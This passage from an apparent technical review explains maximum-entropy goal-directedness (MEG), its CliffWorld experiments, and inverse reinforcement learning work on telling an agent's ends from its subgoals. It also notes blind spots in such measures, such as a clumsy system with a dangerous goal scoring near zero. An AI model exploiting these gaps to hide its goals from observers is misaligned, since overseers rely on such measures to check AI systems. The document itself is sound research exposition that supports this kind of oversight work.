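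They tried the method on a triangle that moves in four directions on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Modelled as an agent, the triangle has one of the balloons as its goal, and takes a best step towards it with probability 1 − ε and some other step with probability ε. Modelled as a device, the triangle follows a rule that sets each move based on its last move and the contents of the square ahead. There are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, such rules before adding any randomness. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability, so a lower number means a better prediction.

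| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes a slow route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Changes balloons partway | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path to the magenta balloon was about 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device. The slow route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the triangle still looked more like an agent because a simple reflex would rarely have reached that balloon. For the path that switched balloons, the agent figure of 30.3 assumes that agents sometimes change goals. If agents had to keep one goal throughout, the figure would be 92.1, and the triangle would look more like a device.

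The random path shows a limitation of having only two hypotheses. Assigning a probability of one quarter to each of the 100 moves would have given 138.6, so both hypotheses predicted the path worse than chance. The observer must still choose between them, and ends up 92% confident that the triangle is a device.

A small calculation supports Kenton and colleagues' objection about systems with very few possible behaviours. Suppose the mouse on the ice has two options, sees nothing before it moves, and goes right in all ten rounds. The formulas used for the triangle then give this record a probability of 1/11 under either hypothesis, so the observer learns nothing from it, and a thousand more rounds would not help.

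Their other objection, about systems that are optimal by accident, also applies to the triangle. The experimenters could make it follow any path they liked, so the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon counted as an agent even though it had no goal of its own.

### The most random policy that does equally well

MacDermott and colleagues use random choice as the baseline instead of the device hypothesis. Their measure, **maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG)**, is how much better an observer predicts a policy by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it picks every action with equal probability.

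To predict anything from a goal, the observer needs a model of how a system with that goal would behave. The model should allow for imperfect choices, since a mouse that goes to the cheese four times out of five still seems to want it. MacDermott and colleagues derive such a model from the idea of entropy.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. If the options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

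H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, a choice with odds of 80 to 20 has 0.50, and a certain choice has 0. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most random distribution that fits what one knows, because any other would add an assumption. MacDermott and colleagues apply this principle to competence. For every level of expected utility that some policy can reach, they find the most random policy that reaches it. These policies range from the worst possible performance to the best, and an observer can use any of them to predict the system's behavior.

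In the paper's example, a mouse on a dry floor sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right, which are equally likely, and then goes towards it or away from it. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse approaches the cheese with probability 0.8, its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A mouse that always approached cheese on the right, but approached cheese on the left only 60% of the time, would also average 0.6. Its choices would have an average entropy of 0.34 nats, compared with 0.50 for a mouse that approaches with probability 0.8 on both sides. The goal doesn't explain why a mouse would treat the two sides differently, and the most random policy with the same expected utility treats them alike.

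For systems that act several times, the measure uses causal entropy, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced for inverse reinforcement learning. Each action's entropy depends only on the information available to the system when it acts, not on later events. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that if the environment's randomness counted towards the total, a policy could raise its entropy just by heading for places where unpredictable things happen. For example, the policy with the highest entropy for a mouse might be to look for ice.

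Causal entropy was already well established in inverse reinforcement learning. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method built on it as the most popular form. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) justifies choosing the policy with the highest causal entropy as the least biased explanation. Ziebart's method finds a weighted sum of chosen features that reproduces the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues start from a goal, which need not be a weighted sum of features, and measure how far the system can be seen as pursuing it.

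### Scoring the mouse

For a policy π and a utility function U, the definition is

MEG = max E[ Σ ( log π\*(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ].

The sum covers all the system's decisions. For each one, s is what the system observes, d is the action it takes and n is the number of actions available. E is the average over what happens when the system follows π. The policy π\* comes from the set of most random policies for U, and the maximum selects the one that best predicts π.

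For the mouse that approaches the cheese with probability 0.8, the best prediction is a policy that does the same. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's action is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

A coin toss gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable from the goal, so its score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

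When there is only one decision, the most random policies all have a simple form, known as softmax. The probability of each action is proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of the action).

The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. As β grows, the policy chooses the best action more and more reliably, and a negative β favours the worst action. For the mouse, the softmax policy approaches the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). This equals 0.8 when β = log 2, since 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The same formula gives the scores of more and less reliable mice:

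| Chance of approaching the cheese | Expected utility | Best β | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0 | −1 | −∞ | 0.69 |

The scores fall quickly as a mouse becomes less reliable. A mouse that approaches the cheese four times out of five scores little more than a quarter of the maximum.

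MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as how much evidence a policy provides for goal-directedness over chance. Suppose the mouse approaches the cheese in eight of ten rounds. This record is about 6.9 times as probable for a mouse that approaches with probability 0.8 as for one that tosses a coin, and 6.9 is the exponential of 10 × 0.19, where 0.19 is the MEG per round. If the mouse approaches in all ten rounds, the record is 1,024 times as probable for a mouse that always approaches as for one that tosses a coin.

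MEG improves on the agent-or-device comparison for systems with only two options, since even a single choice can score up to 0.69 nats. But it compares the goal only with chance, which is easy to beat. For example, a triangle might run clockwise around a block of four squares. If the observer supposes that its goal is to stay in those squares, two of its four possible moves serve the goal at each step, so the goal predicts each move with probability one half instead of one quarter. Over 25 steps that adds up to about 17 nats. A reflex such as "always turn right" would predict every move, but MEG does not take such rules into account. A high score therefore means that the behaviour is unlikely to be random, but not that a goal is its simplest explanation.

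### What the score depends on

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, does not change the score. A measure of goal-directedness should have this property, because the units of utility are arbitrary. Some simpler measures lack it, such as the average logarithm of the probability that a softmax policy with β fixed at 1 assigns to the agent's actions. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, this average would be −0.13. Doubling the utility of cheese would change it to −0.018, as if the mouse had become more goal-directed. With MEG, halving β compensates for the doubling, so the prediction stays the same.

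Multiplying by −1 turns a love of cheese into an aversion to it, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues want to measure how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident, and very bad performance can be as unlikely to happen by accident as very good performance. For example, someone who gets every answer wrong in a long true-or-false test probably knows the answers. To distinguish very bad performance from very good, one can put a minus sign on the score of a policy that does worse than chance.

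The score ranges from zero to the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of available actions. A system that chooses uniformly at random scores zero. A system that follows a unique optimal policy, or a unique worst one, reaches the maximum. If several actions are equally good, the most random optimal policy divides its choices evenly among them. Suppose a mouse has four ways to go, two of which lead to the cheese. If it always takes the same one of those two, knowing the goal lets us predict its choice with probability one half, and it scores log 4 − log 2 = 0.69 instead of the maximum of 1.39. The lower score makes sense if the score represents evidence, because a mouse moving at random would find the cheese half the time.

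Every decision can add to the total, so systems that act more often can score higher. A score of 69 nats might come from flawless behaviour over 100 two-way choices or from mediocre behaviour over 1,000. Comparing the scores of different systems in different environments can therefore be misleading.

A system that cannot influence an outcome always scores zero for goal-directedness toward it. For example, all of a mouse's policies lead to the same amount of rain, so assuming the mouse wants rain gives no reason to expect one action over another. The observer therefore predicts the uniform policy, which is the baseline.

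### When the observer does not know the goal

An observer may suspect that a recommender system is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues consider a class of utility functions and take the highest MEG among them. The class might contain every utility function that depends on certain target variables, such as the users' preferences. For the mouse, if the only target variable is whether it gets the cheese, there are effectively three possibilities: it prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or doesn't care.

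The target variables can also include things that the system does not influence. Suppose a robot brings tea or coffee according to its instructions, and half of the instructions are for tea. Assuming that the robot prefers one drink predicts what it will bring no better than a coin toss, so its score is zero when the drink is the only target variable. If the instruction is also a target variable, the observer can consider a utility function that rewards bringing the requested drink, and the robot scores 0.69 per order.

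With so much freedom, the observer could again find a utility function that fits any behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer exclude the system's own actions from the target variables.

### How to compute it

There are algorithms for measuring goal-directedness in Markov decision processes, in which a system observes the current state, acts, and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the old state and the action. Every state has a utility, and the system is supposed to maximise the total.

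Finding the most random policies in such a problem requires planning, because an action's value depends on what the system will do later. Soft value iteration works backwards from the last decision. In a shortened notation, the value of action d in state s is

Q(s, d) = E[ U + (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s′, d′)) ],

where s′ is the next state and the sum covers the actions d′ available there. In ordinary planning, the value of the next state would be that of its best action. Here it is a softened maximum, which also rises with the number of good actions, since a partly random policy does better where it has several ways to succeed. The most random policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β Q).

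It remains to find the β that predicts the real policy best. MacDermott and colleagues show that if β rises slightly, the quality of the prediction changes at the rate

(expected utility of the real policy) − (expected utility of the softmax policy).

The algorithm raises β when the real policy does better than the model and lowers it when the real policy does worse. For the mouse with an expected utility of 0.6, the search can start at β = 0, where the model's expected utility is 0. Adding the difference between the two expected utilities to β at each step gives 0.60, then 0.66, then 0.68, approaching log 2, or about 0.69. Predictive accuracy has only one peak as β varies, so the search cannot get stuck on a lower one. For an optimal policy, β grows without limit, but the score still approaches the right value.

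This rate of change depends on the real policy only through its expected utility, and every policy scores zero at β = 0. So for a given goal, two policies with the same expected utility always get the same score. For example, the mouse that always approaches cheese on the right and approaches cheese on the left 60% of the time scores 0.19, the same as the mouse that treats both sides alike.

If the goal is unknown, the algorithm represents the utility function with a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters along with β. This search may not find the best utility function, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score.

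The main practical difficulty is the amount of computation, because the algorithm has to solve the planning problem again for every state after each adjustment. That is easy on a small grid, and a personal laptop was enough for the experiments, but a system described by 30 yes-or-no features has over a billion possible states. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation may be intractable for large problems. Estimating the values from samples would take less computation, but the result would be approximate.

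The algorithms need access to the environment, but not a causal graph. An observer has to be able to run other policies there and measure the results, because the score depends on what more competent and less competent systems would have done. Recordings of the system's own behaviour can replace the average over π, but not the runs of other policies.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the system one square further up than its chosen move would take it. The reward is 10 for each step in the goal square, -10 for each step on the cliff, and -1 for any other step. They measured how goal-directed each policy was with respect to this reward and with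 respect to the best utility function that a small neural network could find.

In one experiment, they added noise to a policy so that it sometimes took an action other than the best one.

| Noise (ε) | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
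| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

As expected, both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes noisier. But the known-utility score is already surprisingly low at 10% noise. An optimal policy scores 37.8 on the same task, so this noise lowers the score by about 94%, even though the policy still takes the best action most of the time.

This is probably because the score depends only on expected utility, which a few mistakes near a cliff can greatly reduce. In an invented example, a walker on a ledge chooses once between stepping forward (utility 1), standing still (0) and stepping off (−20). The walker steps forward with 90% probability and takes each of the other actions with 5% probability, so its expected utility is −0.1. The table compares the walker with the most random policy that has the same expected utility.

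| Action | Utility | Walker | Most random policy with the same expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward | 1 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Step off | −20 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Someone who minded falling 20 times as much as they liked moving forward would rarely step off, and would have little reason to prefer walking to standing. This goal therefore predicts the walker badly, and the walker scores 0.29 out of a possible 1.10. If the observer instead assumes that falling is no worse than standing still, the prediction fits the walker exactly and the score rises to 0.70. Similarly, the neural network in CliffWorld could have learned a utility function that penalized the noisy policy's mistakes less, which would explain the policy's score of 26.1.

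A low score for a known goal does not show that a system has no goals, or even that it does not pursue this one. The system may pursue the goal steadily but make the kind of mistakes that are worst for achieving it. This is a problem for safety research because a clumsy system with a dangerous goal could score close to zero for that goal.

The known-utility score also rises slightly between 80% and 90% noise. This would make sense if ε is the probability of taking an action other than the best one, as it is for Orseau and colleagues. The policy would then be completely random at 75% noise, since there are four actions. At 90%, it would take the best action less often than a random policy does, and MEG counts avoiding a goal as goal-directed.

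In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by extending the goal to cover 1, 2, 3 or 4 squares along both the top row and the last column, and they scored an optimal policy for each version.

| Length of goal region | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With a larger goal region, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for the goal. This explains the fall from 37.8 to 16.8. The unknown-utility score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path more precisely than the real reward, which covers the whole region. The utility function with the highest score therefore need not be the one that the system was built to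 maximise.

Two of the figures do not fit this explanation. When the goal is one square, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known-utility score. It should be at least as high, provided the network can represent the real reward, because it is the score for the best of many utility functions. The search for a utility function gives only a lower bound, and its results for this version varied by about 2.6 between runs, so it probably missed the best function.

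The known-utility score also rises from 16.8 to 18.9 when the goal grows from three squares to four. MacDermott and colleagues say the score falls as the task gets easier, and they do not discuss this exception. One possible cause is a drop in the number of equally good routes. Suppose a goal square is two steps to the right and one step up. A walker can take these three steps in three orders, so the goal does not predict which route it will choose. If the square two steps to the right also becomes a goal, only one route is shortest, and the goal predicts every step. Enlarging a goal can thus reduce the number of optimal policies and raise the score. Checking whether this happened in CliffWorld would require counting the tied actions in each version.

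### Can a rock get a high score?

MEG takes into account how other policies would perform, but this doesn't answer Kenton and colleagues' objection about accidental success. Suppose the rock that happens to fit a pipe could have had any of 100 sizes, only one of which would block the water. If an observer treats the size as a decision and the blockage as the goal, the rock's size is the one optimal choice out of 100. Its score is log 100, or 4.6 nats, which is the maximum. A plug that an engineer cut to fit would get the same score. The comparison with other sizes shows that the fit would be unlikely by chance, but not whether the size was chosen to block the water.

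A longer record of behaviour can rule out some accidental successes. A mouse that picks a side at random will rarely find the cheese ten times in a row. Variety within the environment also helps. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a mouse that always goes right finds it half the time and scores zero. A habit can still be mistaken for a goal in environments where both lead to the same actions.

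The three mice on the ice are such a case. At p = 0.75 and q = 0.9 they all go right, which is the only optimal choice for getting cheese, so all three score 0.69 for that goal. The ordinary score would not separate them even if the experimenter changed the odds and measured it again. In every setting the mice had to choose between one best action and one worst action, and MEG gives both the maximum score. Adding a minus sign for results worse than chance does separate them, if each mouse learns the new odds before it chooses:

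| Setting | Wants the cheese | Wants the right-hand square | Goes right from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75, q = 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| p = 0.25, q = 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| p = 0.75, q = 0.1 | 0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| p = 0.25, q = 0.1 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

Only the mouse that wants cheese has a high positive score throughout. MacDermott and colleagues similarly propose measuring MEG under interventions, but leave this for future work. They regard the lack of such tests as the main drawback of their measure compared with Kenton and colleagues' method. The current score describes behaviour only in the situations the system actually meets, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if different actions at the start lead them to spend their time in different places.

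Measuring MEG under interventions would also bring back the problem of frozen policies, because a mouse that wants cheese but cannot learn the new odds would get the same scores as the mouse with the habit.

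## When does behaviour fit a subgoal as well as it fits the end?

When the cheese is usually on the right, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants the right-hand square both go right, and an observer can predict either mouse equally well from either goal. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. MacDermott and colleagues, who proposed it, prove that in cases like this MEG never scores the end higher than the subgoal, which they call a pseudo-terminal goal. Changing the environment can make one goal predict behaviour better than the other. Research on inverse reinforcement learning has shown how many environments an observer needs, and which differences between goals no change of environment can reveal.

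### Why the subgoal scores at least as high

The theorem concerns mediators that carry all of a decision's influence on a later outcome. Let D be the decisions, T the outcome and S the mediators. S screens off D from T if it blocks every connection between them in the causal graph. An observer who knows S can then work out the chance of each outcome without knowing the agent's decision or its policy. On the ice, the mouse's position screens off its choice from the cheese, because the chance of cheese depends only on where the mouse lands. Whenever S screens off D from T,

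MEG for S ≥ MEG for T.

Each side is the score of the best utility function on those variables, so the observer may try any ranking of positions and any ranking of cheese outcomes.

The proof turns every goal about T into a goal about S that makes the same predictions. Take any utility function U_T on the outcome. Then give each value s of the mediators the average utility of the outcomes that follow it:

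U_S(s) = Σ P(T = t | S = s) × U_T(t),

where the sum covers all outcomes t. Suppose cheese is worth 1 to the mouse and is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Being on the right is then worth 0.9 and being on the left is worth 0.1. Choosing right then has an expected utility of 0.70, whether the observer counts positions or cheese.

U_S and U_T give every policy the same expected utility, because a policy can change how often each s occurs but not what follows from s. They therefore share the same most random policy at each level of expected utility. MEG uses only those policies to make its predictions, so U_S predicts the agent's behaviour exactly as well as U_T. The observer can find a matching U_S for every utility function on T, so the best utility function on S must score at least as high as the best one on T.

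Suppose the mouse goes right with probability 0.8. We can predict this probability exactly by assuming either that the mouse likes cheese or that it likes the right-hand square, so both goals score 0.19 nats.

The subgoal can also score higher than the end. Suppose a mouse can move to any of four squares, two of which lead to cheese, and always chooses the same one of those two. The goal of getting cheese scores 0.69, while the goal of reaching that square predicts the mouse's choice perfectly and scores 1.39. An observer who took the highest-scoring goal to be the end would pick the wrong one.

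A mediator may score much lower than the end if it does not screen off the decision from the end. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse sees it and approaches it with probability 0.8. The cheese's location affects both the mouse's choice and whether it eats, which links the two by a route that bypasses the mouse's position. The mouse goes to each side half the time, so no ranking of the two sides predicts its choices better than a coin toss. Position therefore scores 0, while cheese scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues explain that an agent may want a mediator to take different values in different circumstances, in which case it need not look directed towards that mediator at all.

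### Evidence of distant goals

The theorem implies that an agent directed towards something next week must also be directed towards something tomorrow, provided that tomorrow's variables include everything through which today's actions affect next week. An observer therefore doesn't have to look arbitrarily far ahead to find evidence of a goal, which could help in checking whether an AI system has long-term plans.

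For example, a trading program's choices today might affect next year's profit through both its bank balance and its customers' trust. An observer who measures only the balance could get a low score for a program that is strongly directed at profit. Even if the observer measures both, the best-fitting utility function might be a complicated ranking of combinations of money and trust. The score would show that the program is steering towards some goal, but the observer might not recognise that goal as a step towards profit.

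Whether behaviour fits a subgoal as well as it fits the end also depends on the agent's later decisions. MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that smells which way the cheese is and moves twice. The state after both moves screens off both decisions from the final utility, but the state after the first move cannot, because the second decision comes later. To find evidence tomorrow of a goal for next week, an observer has to measure only the decisions the agent makes up to tomorrow and treat its later behaviour as part of the environment.

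### Pooling two environments

The proof works only if the probability of each outcome given the mediators stays the same. An experimenter who moves the cheese changes this probability. At q = 0.9, the right-hand square is worth 0.9 and the left-hand square 0.1. At q = 0.1 these values are reversed, so no fixed ranking of the squares fits both cases.

MacDermott and colleagues leave measuring MEG under interventions to future work, so the following calculation only illustrates how it might be done. Suppose q is 0.9 in half of the rounds and 0.1 in the other half, and the mouse learns q before choosing a policy for each half. The observer must explain all the rounds with one utility function and one value of the rationality parameter β.

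A mouse that wants cheese goes right with probability 0.8 in the first half of the rounds and left with probability 0.8 in the second. Going right rather than left raises its chance of cheese by 0.4 in the first half and lowers it by 0.4 in the second. If cheese is worth 1 and β is 3.47, the cheese goal predicts both probabilities exactly, which is 0.19 nats per round better than chance. A fixed preference for one square predicts the same probability of going right in both halves. Since the mouse goes right in half of all rounds, the best such prediction is one half, which is no better than chance.

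For a mouse that keeps going right with probability 0.8 in both halves, the results swap.

| Behaviour when the cheese moves | Gain from a fixed utility on cheese | Gain from a fixed utility on position |
|---|---|---|
| Switches sides | 0.19 | 0 |
| Keeps going right | 0 | 0.19 |

The observer must use the same β for both halves. If the observer could choose a new β for each half, a negative value would turn a liking into an aversion whenever that improved the fit, and all four entries would be 0.19. If the experimenter changed only the ice, each square would keep the same chance of cheese, so the theorem would still apply and the observer would predict the same behaviour from either goal in every round.

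The subgoal also fits as well as the end if the observer lets it depend on the odds. "Be on the right in the first half and on the left in the second" predicts the first mouse's behaviour as well as the cheese does. This follows from the theorem because position and the odds together screen off the mouse's choice from the cheese. So the pooled score rules out a fixed preference for one square, but not a preference that changes whenever the cheese moves. The cheese goal is the better explanation because it covers both halves with a single preference, although MEG doesn't account for simplicity.

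### How many environments are enough?

The pooled calculation compares two goals that the observer already has in mind. Inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, is the problem of finding which of all possible reward functions an agent is maximising. A reward function gives the agent a reward at each step, and the agent maximises the total after multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and a lower γ means the agent cares less about the future.

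Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly what a single environment leaves open. They assume that the agent values randomness in its own choices as well as reward, so it takes better actions more often but never rules any action out. The observer knows the agent's policy π, the discount factor, the weight λ that the agent puts on randomness, and the probability P of each next state. Now choose any function v that gives a number to each state. The reward function

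r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly the observed policy, and v(s) is then the value of state s, which is the total that the agent can expect from there on.

Since v can be any function, the policy alone gives no information about the values of states. A state may attract the agent because of the reward there or because of where it leads. Telling ends from subgoals is the same problem as separating immediate from future rewards, which Cao and colleagues see as the fundamental challenge of inverse reinforcement learning.

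Behaviour in one environment is not enough to determine the reward function. With three squares and two possible moves in each, a reward function consists of six numbers. The policy gives only one number per square, the probability of going right, so three numbers remain free.

A second environment supplies more equations for the same unknown rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward function, up to an added constant, if they are different enough. This condition holds when a change to the values of states in one environment can offset a change to the values in the other only if at least one of the changes is the same for every state. The environments may differ in their transition probabilities or in how much the agent discounts the future.

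Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express this requirement as a condition that a computer can easily check. For each action a, they put the matrices I − γ₁P₁ₐ and I − γ₂P₂ₐ side by side, then stack the results for all actions. Here I is the identity matrix, and P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ contain the transition probabilities in the two environments. With n states, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1.

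In one test, an agent moved around a grid of 100 squares and sometimes went to a random neighbouring square instead of the one it chose. Two environments, one with random moves 20% of the time and the other 40%, were enough to recover the reward. Two agents with different discount factors in the same environment were also enough.

Two such similar environments are enough because the agent is partly random, so how often it makes a choice shows how strongly it prefers that choice. The pooled mouse, by contrast, had to see the cheese change sides. Suppose the experimenter lowers q only from 0.9 to 0.7, so that right is still the better choice. Choosing right now adds only 0.2 to the chance of cheese, so with β = 3.47 a mouse that wants cheese goes right 67% of the time, while a mouse that wants the square still goes right 80% of the time.

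The difference exists but is hard to detect. An observer would need about 60 rounds on average to gather 20-to-1 evidence that the first mouse wants cheese, compared with about 4 if q fell to 0.1. Cao and colleagues similarly warn that when the equations for two environments are almost redundant, small errors in the estimated policy can cause large errors in the reward. The calculation also assumes that the mouse makes mistakes more often when they matter less. A system that errs for other reasons could mislead the observer.

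**An agent that never errs.** Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that always takes the best action, so each choice shows only which option it prefers. They let the experimenter choose any transition probabilities and assume that the reward depends only on the state. Their method has two stages:

1. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one state of a pair or switch to the other. This halves the number of candidates for the best state in each experiment. The same procedure finds the worst state.
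2. In each remaining state, the agent can either stay or take a gamble between the best and worst states. By adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent, the experimenter finds how much that state is worth on a scale from 0 to 1.

The experimenter can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. With 100 states, the experimenter needs about 7 experiments to find the best state, 7 to find the worst and 7 more to measure every other state to within 0.01.

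One example tests whether a waypoint is also an end. An agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x, and some of these paths go through square y. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at y. Its behaviour in the original maze fits both explanations. Moving the walls reveals that y is rewarding in itself, and another maze shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. These experiments therefore show how much the agent values y compared with x, which the link-cutting test does not.

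Few experimenters could arrange arbitrary gambles between states, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. This experimenter picks each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. The true rewards were 10 in one square, 1 in five squares and 0 elsewhere. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged the reward in at least one square by more than 5, so it could not reliably distinguish the main goal from the minor ones.

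*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also chooses environments one after another for a human expert to act in. Collecting human demonstrations takes much more effort than observing an artificial agent. For AI systems, the number of environments may therefore be less of an obstacle than the need for the agent to adapt to each one.

All these results assume that the agent keeps the same reward function and chooses well in every environment. Rolland and colleagues point out that the observations could come from a single agent that adapts as its environment changes. A frozen policy may not adapt, and retraining it in each environment would show only what the training rewards.

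### What no change of dynamics reveals

However many environments the observer tries, some ambiguity about the agent's rewards remains, though it doesn't affect which outcomes are ends. Rewards, like utilities, have no fixed zero. Amin and Singh cannot recover their scale either, because an agent that always takes the best action behaves the same if all its rewards double.

An agent that gets the same reward everywhere is a harder case, because it could behave in any way. If an agent never has to choose at random, unlike the partly random agent in Cao and colleagues' model, no series of experiments can rule out that its reward is the same everywhere. Amin and Singh accept this limit and require their method to work only for agents whose reward varies.

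**Things the agent cannot influence.** Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments is enough to identify an agent's reward if the state includes an exogenous variable, whose next value depends only on its own previous value. For example, a mouse cannot change the weather, so we can't tell from its choices whether it likes rain. The result holds even if the weather differs between environments and affects how the mouse moves.

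This limitation is less serious than it sounds, because an agent has no reason to pursue something it cannot influence. In a grid with wind, Rolland and colleagues could not recover the reward, but after observing agents under four different winds, they could train a policy that was optimal under a new one. They prove more generally that observing agents in two environments is enough to predict optimal behaviour in a third if and only if observing an agent in the third would reveal nothing more about the reward.

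They also studied a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. Again they could not recover the reward from two environments, but they could recover it exactly after assuming that it was a weighted sum of known quantities, namely sales, existing capital and investment. This assumption makes the result easier to interpret, but the observer has to know in advance what the firm might value.

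**Reward shaping.** Another ambiguity looks more like the difference between an end and a subgoal. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell studied potential-based shaping, which changes a reward function by adding

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from state s to state s′. The potential Φ can be any function of the state, provided it is zero in states where the task ends. As Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, explain, this never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the transition probabilities.

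For example, let Φ be 5 in a doorway and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.9. A mouse gets a bonus of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 when it enters the doorway and loses 5 when it leaves. If it leaves on the next step, discounting reduces the loss to 4.5, which cancels the bonus. If it never leaves, it loses 0.5 at every step, and these losses also add up to 4.5 after discounting. The doorway therefore adds nothing to the mouse's total, however long the mouse stays and however often it returns.

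No rearrangement of the maze would distinguish this mouse from one that is indifferent to doorways. None of its choices depend on its liking for doorways, so it is hard to say what that liking consists of. A mouse that enjoyed being in the doorway and lost nothing by leaving would get a higher total by staying longer, so some mazes would reveal its preference.

This is consistent with the proof that two environments are enough, because Cao and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action. Writing the doorway bonus in that form requires averaging it over the states the action might lead to, and that average changes with the transition probabilities. The bonus would therefore be a different reward function in each environment, which their assumptions exclude. Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state as well, so the same bonus can apply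 in every environment.

A change in the discount factor can still expose the bonus. If γ fell to 0.5 while the rewards stayed the same, entering the doorway and leaving on the next step would bring a return of 4.5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2, and the mouse would start to seek out doorways.

Skalse and colleagues describe another ambiguity, which changing the transition probabilities does remove. Suppose a mouse that tries to go right gets an extra reward of 1 if it succeeds and loses 3 if it slips to the left. If it succeeds three times out of four, these amounts cancel on average and don't affect its choices. If it succeeds only one time in four, it loses 2 on average, which gives it a reason not to try. An observer also can't detect rewards for impossible steps until an experimenter makes those steps possible. For example, if a door stays locked, the observer can't find out what the mouse would do to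 reach the room behind it.

Skalse and colleagues call an ambiguity harmless for a given application if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in that application. For example, someone who plans to move the cheese needs to know whether the mouse wants the square, but someone who only wants to predict what the mouse does while the cheese stays on the right doesn't.

### When mistaking a subgoal for an end is costly

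*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies what happens when designers train an AI system on a reward that mixes people's ends with their subgoals. In the opening example, an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and chose them to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream.

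They construct a small environment in which even a slight mixture leads to the worst possible result. It has three states: a common state with reward 0, an instrumental state with reward −1, and a terminal state with a large reward M. The agent can stay or move. A move from the common state reaches the instrumental state with only a small probability ε. A second move, from there, takes the agent to the terminal state, after which it returns to the common state.

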